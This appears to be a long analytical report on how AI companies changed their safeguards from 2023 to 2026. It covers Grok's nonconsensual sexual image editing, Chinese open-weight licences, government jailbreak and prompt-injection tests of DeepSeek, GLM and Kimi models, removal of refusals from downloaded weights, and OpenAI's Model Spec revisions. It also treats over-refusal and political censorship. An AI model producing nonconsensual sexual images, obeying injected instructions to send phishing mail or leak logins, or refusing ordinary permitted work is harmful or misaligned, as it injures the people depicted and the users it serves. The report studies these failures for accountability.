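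The documents are the strongest evidence in this account because they do not depend on anyone's memory. The former employees are good witnesses to what they were told to do, but weaker witnesses to why. Two people described Musk's interest in user active seconds. Siddiqui and colleagues quote no order from him to add sexual material, whereas *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds's summary for The Independent, reports that he told engineers to lean into it. The Post's version is safer, in which Musk demanded more engagement and sexual features were one of the ways xAI tried to get it.

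Reporting from June 2026 suggests that sexual content became central to xAI's business. Two recent xAI employees estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar material drove well over half of Grok's traffic, according to Grace Kay and Theo Wayt in The Information (quoted in Gruber, 2026). This is an estimate, and the employees may have seen only part of the traffic. Still, SpaceX, which had by then bought xAI, was promoting the popularity of its video tools to investors without mentioning what many people used them for.

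### A quiet tightening in October 2025

xAI was also adding restrictions during this period, and it did not announce them. In late October 2025 users began to complain that Grok Imagine was rejecting requests it had accepted days earlier. One of them gave a chronology to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025)'s readers in a Reddit comment that the site reported. Almost anything had worked before 15 October. From then until 27 October some requests got through, with more difficulty, and afterwards the system rejected even cartoon breasts. Another user found that turning uploaded photographs into videos had stopped working altogether.

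The restrictions reached different accounts at different times, so some users could not understand others' complaints. xAI seems to have tightened its filters without changing the model. When users uploaded an innocent photograph of two people and asked for a normal video, Grok still made the pair start kissing, and the filter then blocked the result.

All of this rests on user reports, and xAI offered no explanation. PiunikaWeb said a glitch was possible, but a change made in stages over two weeks looks more like a deliberate decision. Some users suspected that xAI wanted to satisfy Apple and Google, which control the app stores. The timing fits poorly with a simple race to loosen rules, because paying customers reported a much more restricted "Spicy" mode in the same month that OpenAI, the market leader, announced its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT.

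### Editing photographs on X

The October restrictions did not carry over to xAI's next product. On Christmas Eve, Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and videos (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*). Anyone with an X account could use the feature, and Grok posted the results publicly. By then, people had been asking Grok to undress women for months. In June, one X post complaining about it drew more than 27 million views.

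X was badly prepared. It caught child abuse material mainly by matching pictures against a database of known illegal images, which would not include newly edited photographs. X's safety staff struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour had announced their departures in early December.

On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from it, about 14 times as many.

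Four estimates of how many of these images were sexual used different methods. The best-known figure, about 6,700 an hour, comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the European research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 images that 8,500 users had requested. He had a Google model label the apparent age, gender and clothing of the person in each image, then checked 100 of the images by hand. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used one AI model to find images of women in a much larger set and another to judge whether those images were sexual, and reviewed a selection themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit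 group, estimated the total from a random sample.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours of posts, early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
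| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The New York Times figure averages about 8,300 images an hour over its period, and CCDH's averages about 11,400. Oh's estimate is lower, but it covers a single day. CCDH's is the highest partly because it uses the broadest definition, which includes men and ordinary swimwear. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X, so CCDH is hardly neutral, but the other three groups also found sexual images in very large numbers.

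None of these counts shows how many people had consented. AFP noted this gap in CCDH's report and got only the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" from xAI. In Bouchaud's data, 97.5% of the replies that summoned Grok were to somebody else's post. That figure covers every kind of request, not only image requests, but it suggests that people were rarely editing photographs of themselves. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people in them were probably private individuals or minor influencers.

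The number of images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud, who checked by hand, found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing in a sample of about the same size, less than a third of CCDH's rate. Musk replied in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His denial and the counts could both be true, because CCDH included children in swimwear and Musk spoke only of nakedness. But some xAI workers had told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material at work.

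Under pressure from regulators, X restricted the feature in stages. By 13–14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), but Grok's website and app would still produce far more explicit images.

### Musk's argument from the video wars

Musk defended the sexual content on business grounds. "VHS won in the end", he posted, "in part because they allowed spicy mode" (quoted in *Grok's nonconsensual porn problem is part of a long, gross legacy*). The VHS videocassette beat its competitor Betamax in the 1980s, and a popular explanation is that the pornography industry backed VHS.

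Musk was unusually direct about motive when he said that allowing pornography helps a product win its market. Companies that loosen their rules usually say they are correcting excessive caution, as Altman did over erotica. *xAI Reins In Grok After Explicit Content Spiral* (Chepkorir, 2026) also described Grok's looser controls as part of how xAI set it apart from competitors. Several American states have since sued on the same theory. Virginia and Oregon allege that "Spicy" mode was a way to "push its lagging product to tens of millions of new users", as Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* reported. New Mexico alleges that xAI marketed content that rival models prohibit and ignored warnings from employees and testers, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims, but Musk's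 post could weaken the defence.

The comparison with VHS is a weak argument for Grok's image editor because Grok let customers make sexual pictures of women without their consent, whereas the performers in films on VHS had agreed to appear. Even if "Spicy" mode for imaginary adults is good business, xAI could have offered it without allowing sexual pictures of real people.

### A new name and tighter terms

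xAI's change of name came during 2026. SpaceXSI still called itself xAI in its consumer terms of April. The new name appears in its usage policy of 14 August, and in consumer terms updated on 12 October the contracting company is SpaceXAI LLC. The letters "SI" stand for "Super Intelligence".

The wording of the usage policy has become less inviting. In January 2025 the company told customers they were free to use Grok "as you see fit", provided that they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected its guardrails. SpaceXSI has since dropped that phrase, though it still aims to "maximize your control". The policy also prohibits "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its limits, and has a newer ban on undressing real people.

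The company now uses its terms against customers. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case (Stanciuc 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In September it accused a Pennsylvania man of the same thing and asked a Texas federal court to make him cover its losses under the contract (Brewer 2026, *SpaceXAI Says Alleged Grok Child Porn Maker Must Indemnify It*). When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, X's safety team replied that people who made such images had "deliberately" broken the rules. That may well be true of these users, but it does not explain why Grok produced images that the rules prohibit.

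## Chinese developers and open weights: permission through licences

xAI could tighten Grok within weeks in January 2026 because Grok ran on computers that xAI controlled. A company that publishes open weights gives up that control. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. From then on, as the blog Interconnected explained, anyone with enough computing power could run the model without dealing with Moonshot at all.

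Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, because the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most users go to a hosting company instead. Willison found that OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, offered K3 from seven hosts on release day, mostly at Moonshot's own price. Each host, rather than Moonshot, decides whether to add filters and which accounts to close.

A downloaded copy of a model keeps only its licence and what the model learned in training, including when to refuse. A user can ignore the licence, and someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of Chinese open weights as exposing the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

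Critics often claim that Chinese developers compete by offering fewer restrictions. The developers' licences, advertising and model behaviour give conflicting evidence about this claim.

### Banned uses in the licences

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, began with a licence dated 23 October 2023 (DeepSeek, 2023). An attachment bans eleven kinds of use, including "military use in any way", exploiting minors, spreading false information to hurt people, harassment and discrimination. Much of the wording matches the OpenRAIL licence that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Most of the bans protect people other than the user, so on paper DeepSeek set minimum limits on use.

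DeepSeek's licence also required anyone who hosted the model or passed on a modified version to include the same bans in their own terms. This applied even to new models trained on the original's outputs, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it had no obvious way to control a copy on someone else's server. In practice, it would have to identify the user and sue in a Hangzhou court under Chinese law.

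DeepSeek dropped the list of banned uses 15 months later, when it released its R1 model under the MIT licence on 20 January 2025. This short, standard licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek (2025) advertised the change with the slogan "Distill & commercialize freely!" and allowed its API customers to train other models on R1's outputs. Its V3 model, released under the old terms, moved to the MIT licence soon afterwards, as a participant noted in the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*.

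The slogan suggests a commercial motive. DeepSeek wanted other companies to build on R1, but they had to copy a list of restrictions into their own contracts and enforce it, which discouraged them. DeepSeek probably dropped the protections for third parties because they came with conditions that customers disliked. This still counts as competition removing a minimum standard, though DeepSeek could barely have enforced it.

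Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also dropped its restrictions on use. The 2023 licence for its first open chatbot, ChatGLM-6B, barred commercial, military and illegal use, along with anything that might undermine China's national security or unity. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in July 2025. Alibaba's first Qwen licence, also from 2023, had fewer restrictions, mainly on very large companies and anyone using the model to improve a rival one. Alibaba released most of its Qwen2 models under Apache 2.0, another standard licence without banned uses, in June 2024, and all its open Qwen3 models under the same licence in April 2025.

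The conditions Moonshot has added to its licences are commercial. The Kimi K2 licence, from July 2025, is the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence goes further. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially. Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The licence itself requires a contract and credit from these large hosts, but Moonshot could use the agreements to demand filters as well, and so recover some of the control it gave up.

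MiniMax, a Shanghai company, is the exception. In an early licence, it required users to follow a Prohibited Uses Policy and forbade them to use its models to improve other language models. It released M2 under the MIT licence in October 2025, and M2.5 under a modified MIT licence that also requires displaying the model's name. With M2.7, MiniMax returned to its own terms, which prohibit commercial use without its written permission and ban all military use, according to AI-Radar's *MiniMax M2.7*, a report on a minor technology site.

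| Developer | First terms compared | Later terms | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Own licence, October 2023 | MIT, from January 2025 | Dropped a list of eleven |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Own licence, 2023 | MIT, by July 2025 | Dropped bans on military and illegal use |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Own licence, 2023 | Apache 2.0, June 2024 to April 2025 | Mostly commercial limits from the start |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | MIT plus a credit clause, July 2025 | Separate agreement for large hosts, July 2026 | New conditions are commercial |
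| MiniMax | Own licence with a Prohibited Uses Policy | MIT for M2, own terms again for M2.7 | Dropped, then restored |

Between 2023 and 2025, the licences generally moved toward fewer written bans, but they have since diverged. Moonshot and MiniMax tightened their terms in 2026, mainly to protect their own sales.

### What the developers advertise

Unlike xAI, which promised to answer "spicy questions", Chinese developers do not seem to market their models as lax. DeepSeek presented R1 as equal to OpenAI's o1 and free to build on. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* opens with the model's size, its handling of images and its ability to read a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between two Claude models in coding ability.

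Chinese developers' silence about permissiveness is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Chinese company could hardly advertise an unrestricted chatbot. China's rules require models to align with "socialist core values", according to The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025).

The people who modify open-weight models are often the ones who advertise them as less restricted. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China, and promoted it as uncensored. The developer Eric Hartford takes a broader approach with his Dolphin models, which he builds on weights from several Chinese and Western companies and also describes as uncensored. A permissive licence allows both kinds of modification, and the original developer gets wider use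 of its model without having to advertise it as uncensored itself.

Buyers give other reasons for choosing Chinese models. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the models' spread through the American economy to cost, customisation and performance close to the best. The committee compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, so it had good reason to mention lax safeguards if it had found that customers wanted them. However, "customisation" could cover both a hospital adapting a model to its own records and somebody removing a model's refusals.

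Download figures also give no evidence that looser models win. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face were 10% of R1's and less than 5% of those of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Gpt-oss, from a company with much stricter rules, therefore had more than twice R1's early downloads. The comparison is rough, because one version of gpt-oss was small enough to run on a good laptop while Kimi needed a server.

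### Government tests of refusals

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used its first DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". The government therefore has a stake in the results. Outsiders also cannot repeat every test because some of the benchmarks are private, but the gaps CAISI measured are large.

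NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. These figures measure how well refusals hold under attack. If a model refuses an ordinary request but answers it after a trick, its safeguards are weak, but its developer has not decided to allow the request.

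The same evaluation also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions designed to derail them from the user's task. In the simulation, they sent phishing e-mails and handed over login details. No customer wants that, so DeepSeek can't have been offering it as a feature. Underinvestment in security explains both results better than a strategy of permissiveness does.

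CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in more detail in July 2026. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers used published methods for getting round refusals. It never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits for software flaws, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The two groups of requests were framed differently, and because security researchers also write exploits, GLM-5.2 may have treated the second group as ordinary technical work.

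GLM-5.2 complied less often on sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, and did not check whether the answers were correct. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own for the model.

The testers ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on their own servers, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' classifiers switched on. Z.ai's hosted service might have refused more. But this is the right comparison for a user who wants to evade controls, because that user would also download the weights. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open model, since a person who hosts it can also remove its refusals.

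*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The evaluation does not show whether American models would have refused, because the testers had switched off the filters on those models to measure their full ability.

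Biology tests by Weidener and colleagues further weaken the claim that Chinese models are lax. The researchers tested 19 models, six of them Chinese, and found no significant link between a provider's jurisdiction and its refusal rate (p = 0.393, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 39% of the time). Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything and DeepSeek V3.2 almost nothing, so an average for Chinese models describes neither. Six models are too few to rule out a modest difference, but they show that Chinese developers have no common policy on refusing biology requests.

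### Censorship in the same models

The models that comply too readily with attackers also refuse political questions. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate political censorship from refusals made for safety. They took requests likely to trigger censorship in China, rewrote them for five other countries, and added prompts based on posts that Twitter had removed or withheld. They sent the resulting 3,600 prompts to seven models. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused a question that was sensitive in China but answered a comparable one about France.

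They also needed to know whether a model was refusing a provocative request or the subject itself. For each request they wrote a bland version that only asked whether the model could answer questions about the topic. They then calculated:

S = 1 − (R_c ÷ R_r)

R_r is the refusal rate for the original requests and R_c the rate for the bland ones. If a model refuses 40% of the originals and 10% of the bland versions, S is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of its refusals disappear when the provocative wording is removed. Yadav and colleagues count the remaining refusals as censorship, because nothing in a bland question is harmful. By this standard, most of the seven models censored to some degree, and five of them were American or European. The method counts only refusals, so it misses models that answer with propaganda.

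CAISI asks models politically sensitive questions and records what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points they agree with. In December 2025, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese-language figure was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the centre had tested.

The gap between languages suggests that Moonshot concentrated its political training on the domestic audience that Chinese regulators care about. This fits a wider pattern in which these companies enforce the limits their government demands and put less effort into protections that mostly benefit people abroad. Calling such a model permissive without naming the subject would be misleading. The political limits are also part of the weights, so they remain when the model runs on a foreign server, although the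 operator can remove them with further training, as Perplexity did.

### Mistral's release without moderation, 2023

Mistral, a European company founded in Paris in 2023, made the clearest early statement that safeguards were other people's responsibility. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 27 September that year. Mistral acknowledged in the announcement that the instruction-tuned version had no moderation mechanisms, and invited the community to help find ways of adding guardrails. 404 Media soon reported that the model would give detailed instructions for murder, and pointed out that nobody could now withdraw it.

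Mistral repeated the position in December with a larger model, Mixtral. The company told developers they could write a prompt banning certain outputs, and warned that without one the model would follow whatever instructions it received. On its hosted service, Mistral offered a standard safety prompt that was off by default.

Mistral chose its permissive defaults deliberately, unlike DeepSeek, whose models failed under attack. Mistral argued that a company building a children's tutor and one building a tool for crime novelists need different limits, and that only the companies know which. That argument is reasonable for swearing or violent fiction, but it works badly for requests to harm a particular person, because that person has no say in what the customer switches on. Mistral's latest models still refuse very little, so the policy has continued after the early publicity.

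Mistral was competing through unrestricted weights more than a year before DeepSeek adopted the MIT licence. Chinese developers therefore did not invent this approach, and they may have been following a European example as much as setting one.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Meta and Google began with stricter terms. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence, with an acceptable use policy that banned violence, child exploitation, weapons development and military uses, among much else. Google released its Gemma models in February 2024 with a prohibited use policy and, like DeepSeek, reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely.

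OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a usage policy that required little more than obeying the law. Google switched from its custom terms to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta kept its list of banned uses through Llama 4 in April 2025, although it had made an exception for American national security agencies in November 2024.

After R1, Google dropped its list, OpenAI published weights without one, and Meta kept its own. There is direct evidence that R1 put pressure on OpenAI to publish weights. Less than two weeks after R1's release, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source. The evidence that R1 influenced licence terms is weaker. Mistral and Alibaba had used Apache 2.0 before R1, and corporate lawyers prefer a standard licence they already know, so OpenAI and Google had reasons to choose it apart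 from R1.

OpenAI did not loosen the model to match the licence. It filtered material about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers out of the training data. It also tried to make the model dangerous through further training, to see what an attacker might achieve, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. Altman had delayed the release in July for more safety tests. OpenAI relied more on safeguards before publication, while it still controlled the model, than on the licence terms.

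### Holding back abilities and weights

By late 2026 several Chinese developers were also restricting or reviewing their models before release. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Alibaba went furthest and unveiled its newest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights.

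Competition on permissiveness would have pushed these companies in the opposite direction. Proposed regulation and reports of misuse fit their decisions better. In October China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of models judged "world-leading". In the same month researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai's review, at least, came before the proposed ban was public. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason, since a company that keeps its best model to itself can charge for all access to it.

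Removing dangerous material from training data may protect less than it appears to. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed cyber-related data, yet its new model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. A model that is good at programming in general may be able to work out much of what its developer left out. Withholding the weights is more reliable, but it works only for new models. People who have copies of earlier Qwen models, which are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, can keep using them.

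## OpenAI's rewritten behaviour rules, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI can loosen or tighten ChatGPT at any time, which Alibaba cannot do with Qwen models that users have already downloaded. OpenAI has rewritten its published rules many times since 2023, and the table lists the changes that matter most for permissiveness.

| Date | Document | What OpenAI changed | Direction | Whom the rule protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
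| January 2024 | Usage policies | Dropped the separate ban on military use | Looser | People whom armed forces might harm |
| February 2025 | Model Spec | Ended the general ban on erotica and gore | Looser | Users and OpenAI's reputation |
| February 2025 | Model Spec | Banned steering users by selective emphasis | Tighter | Users |
| March 2025 | Image rules | Allowed pictures of adult public figures by default | Looser | The people depicted |
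| October 2025 | Model Spec | Added a rule against encouraging emotional reliance | Tighter | Users |
| December 2025 | Model Spec | Added principles for under-18s | Tighter | Teenage users |
| August 2026 | Model Spec | Clarified how the model should relate to teenagers | Tighter | Teenage users |
| 29 October 2026 | Model Spec | Let users override the rule on side effects | Looser | Users and bystanders |
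| 30 October 2026 | Violence rules | Tightened the rules on weapons and past mass attacks | Tighter | Potential victims |

OpenAI loosened its rules mostly before April 2025 and tightened them mostly afterwards. If it had only been matching its most permissive rival, we would expect the reverse, because xAI released its "Spicy" mode in August 2025.

### The first draft, May 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented three objectives, six rules and ten default behaviours. One rule, "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content", covered both erotica and gore and made no exception for adults. It mainly protected users from material they might not want, and OpenAI from embarrassment. In a note beside the rule, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material in age-appropriate settings. OpenAI was therefore considering adult content in ChatGPT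 more than a year before Grok's "Spicy" mode appeared.

Another rule was that the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". In OpenAI's example, the model should decline to tell a user how to get away with shoplifting, but should list shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper who asks what to look out for. A thief could get the same list by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI acknowledged that the list could be misused, but it regarded this as misbehaviour by the user rather than the model, and could punish the user under its usage policies.

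The draft also had a default called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI said it especially wanted feedback on this default and gave the public two weeks to comment on the whole document.

### "Intellectual freedom", February 2025

OpenAI published a much longer version, 63 pages according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, on 12 February 2025. It replaced the general ban on NSFW material with three categories:

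- Prohibited content, which the model must never produce or even rework when a user supplies it.
- Restricted content, such as dangerous technical information and sensitive personal data, which the model must not produce but may rework, for example by translating a text the user already has.
- Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, which the model may produce in appropriate contexts.

OpenAI's rules used "prohibited" for content that was banned without exception, and only one kind of content was in that category. Sherwood News' *Step aside Asimov here are OpenAI's 50 laws of robotics* quoted OpenAI's explanation: "To maximize freedom for our users, only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited." The model still had to refuse instructions for a bomb, hateful content aimed at protected groups and help with violent extremism, and no user or developer could override those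 rules.

OpenAI also rewrote the rule on illegal activity to cover the model's own actions, such as producing illegal content. It moved help with other people's crimes to a separate, equally binding rule against facilitating "illicit behavior". The shop in the shoplifting example therefore lost little protection on paper.

The change in objectives may matter more. In 2024 OpenAI asked the model to consider benefits and harms to many groups, including content creators and the general public. In 2025 OpenAI aimed to prevent "serious harm to our users or others". The newer wording gives the model less reason to avoid minor harms to bystanders.

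OpenAI tightened one rule at the same time. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the model must not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives. Developers who build on the model, who are OpenAI's paying customers, may change its tone or specialise it, but may not have it pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI may withdraw access from developers who break its policies. It also replaced the default about not changing minds with a section called "Seek the truth together", in which the model gives critical feedback when appropriate.

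OpenAI argued that the free exchange of information is necessary for progress as AI tools increasingly shape public debate. It also cited feedback on the first draft, experience with real users and pilot studies with about 1,000 people, though it admitted that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In remarks The Decoder quoted from The Verge, Joanne Jang, of OpenAI's model behaviour team, gave a more practical reason. She said OpenAI could not build one model whose standards "everyone in the world will love".

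Critics noted that OpenAI published the new version three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, when his allies were accusing AI companies of censoring conservatives. OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the administration and said it had long believed in giving users more control. The May 2024 draft partly supports OpenAI's account, because it shows that the company was already reconsidering its rules on sexual content and persuasion under the previous president. But it does not explain why OpenAI chose politically sensitive questions as its main example of the new freedom.

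The Spec also contains a hint of competition. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) explained that it gives developers broad latitude because "those who impose overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive". OpenAI applied this remark to developers and not to itself, but it presumably expects customers to leave an over-restrictive model just as they would an over-restrictive app.

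### Usage policies, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's usage policies bind its customers rather than its models. The early policies were long lists of banned uses, which in 2023 included weapons development, military uses, adult content, payday lending and large-scale political campaigning. In January 2024 OpenAI replaced much of this with a few general principles, such as not using its services to harm yourself or others, followed by more specific rules for developers. It kept the ban on developing or using weapons but dropped the words "military and warfare".

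A general principle can cover cases that nobody thought to list, but it gives customers less warning of what OpenAI will punish and leaves more to the company's discretion. The military change shows how that discretion can weaken protection for third parties. A ban on "harm to others" looks broader than a ban on warfare, but OpenAI can decide that a particular defence contract does no harm, and its later policies allow national security uses that it approves.

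In October 2025 OpenAI merged its policies into one list for all its products. The list barred tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved, and some news reports took this contract term as evidence that ChatGPT would stop giving medical and legal advice. OpenAI replied that the restriction was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. It had made a similar distinction in the first Model Spec, which instructed the model to tell a dizzy user the common causes and leave diagnosis and treatment to a doctor.

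### Pictures of real people, March 2025

When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator in late March 2025, it relaxed several limits. The previous generator would not draw public figures by name, but the new one would draw adult public figures unless they asked OpenAI to exclude them. It could also show hateful symbols in educational or cultural settings, as long as the picture did not endorse them.

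In a post explaining the change, Jang wrote that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals" toward preventing real-world harm, and that its staff should not decide what people may create. She described earlier refusals as too broad. The old system had, for instance, refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier, on the assumption that such a picture must be offensive.

Jang's argument is strong for satire. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians without asking permission, and an image generator that refuses to draw any named politician blocks mostly harmless work. But the opt-out shifted the burden to public figures, who had been protected by default and now had to know about the generator and contact the company that ran it. That is harder for a local councillor than for a head of state with a press office.

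Competition may also have contributed. Grok had been producing pictures of named politicians since August 2024, seven months before OpenAI's change. OpenAI still kept stricter limits than xAI on pictures of children and sexual images of real people. Its change looks like a correction of over-refusal that a looser rival made more urgent.

### Distressed users and teenagers

In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a larger survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not (OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025)). The September version included several of these changes. OpenAI also changed its approach to refusals to "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can, and renamed its most binding rules "root" rules.

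The next month OpenAI added a root rule called "Respect real-world ties". Under it, the model should avoid language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on it, even if they think of it as a companion (OpenAI). xAI had written its companion Ani to encourage exactly that. OpenAI's rule protects users, though some would prefer to do without it. Because it is at root level, a developer who wanted to build a companion like Ani on OpenAI's models could not switch it off with an instruction.

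OpenAI announced its plan to allow erotica that same month, loosening one rule for adults while tightening another for everyone. The two changes are compatible because explicit content and dependence on a chatbot can each occur without the other.

OpenAI published its principles for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 December 2025. The first commitment listed in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) is "Put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". With teenagers, the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play and should not help them hide dangerous behaviour. It should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults, and urge them to contact the emergency services in an emergency. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

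OpenAI said that if its age-prediction system was unsure whether someone was an adult, it would apply the under-18 settings and let adults prove their age. The system will therefore treat some adults as minors, a form of over-refusal that OpenAI has accepted deliberately.

In the version of 18 August 2026, OpenAI added detail on "appropriate relational interactions for teens". The other changes were mostly about accuracy, including guidance on how the model should handle questions built on a false premise and a new section on how it should describe its own abilities and limits.

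### The Spec of 29 October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company said these principles were already in the document and the new order was meant to explain the reasons behind the rules.

Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found no change to the "red lines", the most important protections for other people. In them, OpenAI commits that its models should never be used for serious harms such as acts of violence, the creation of biological or nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance. OpenAI applies the red lines to every deployment, including the API. It also holds ChatGPT to some further principles, such as openness about important rules, but only encourages developers to follow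 these.

Some of the new examples protect private information, including that of people outside the conversation. In one, a user who has privately told ChatGPT that she is pregnant asks it to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant for a meal. The model should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy (Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*). In another, it writes a birthday invitation for a friend who has recently stopped drinking, and suggests ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety.

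The airline example is about honesty toward a third party. A user tells the model to get a $150 change fee waived by any means, and customer service says only bereaved travellers qualify. The model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

#### Side effects

In October 2026 OpenAI weakened the Spec's protection against side effects. A side effect is anything an agent does to the world beyond the task itself, such as spending money, sending e-mails, deleting files or passing work to another agent. Since September 2025 the Spec had required the model to minimise such effects and to prefer steps that it can undo. This was a root rule in the October 2025 text, and OpenAI wanted the least disruption "to the user, as well as non-users". It is now a user-level rule, which a user or developer can override by explicit instruction. Infobae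 reported that OpenAI also gave clearer guidance on what counts as authorisation and how to weigh one goal against another.

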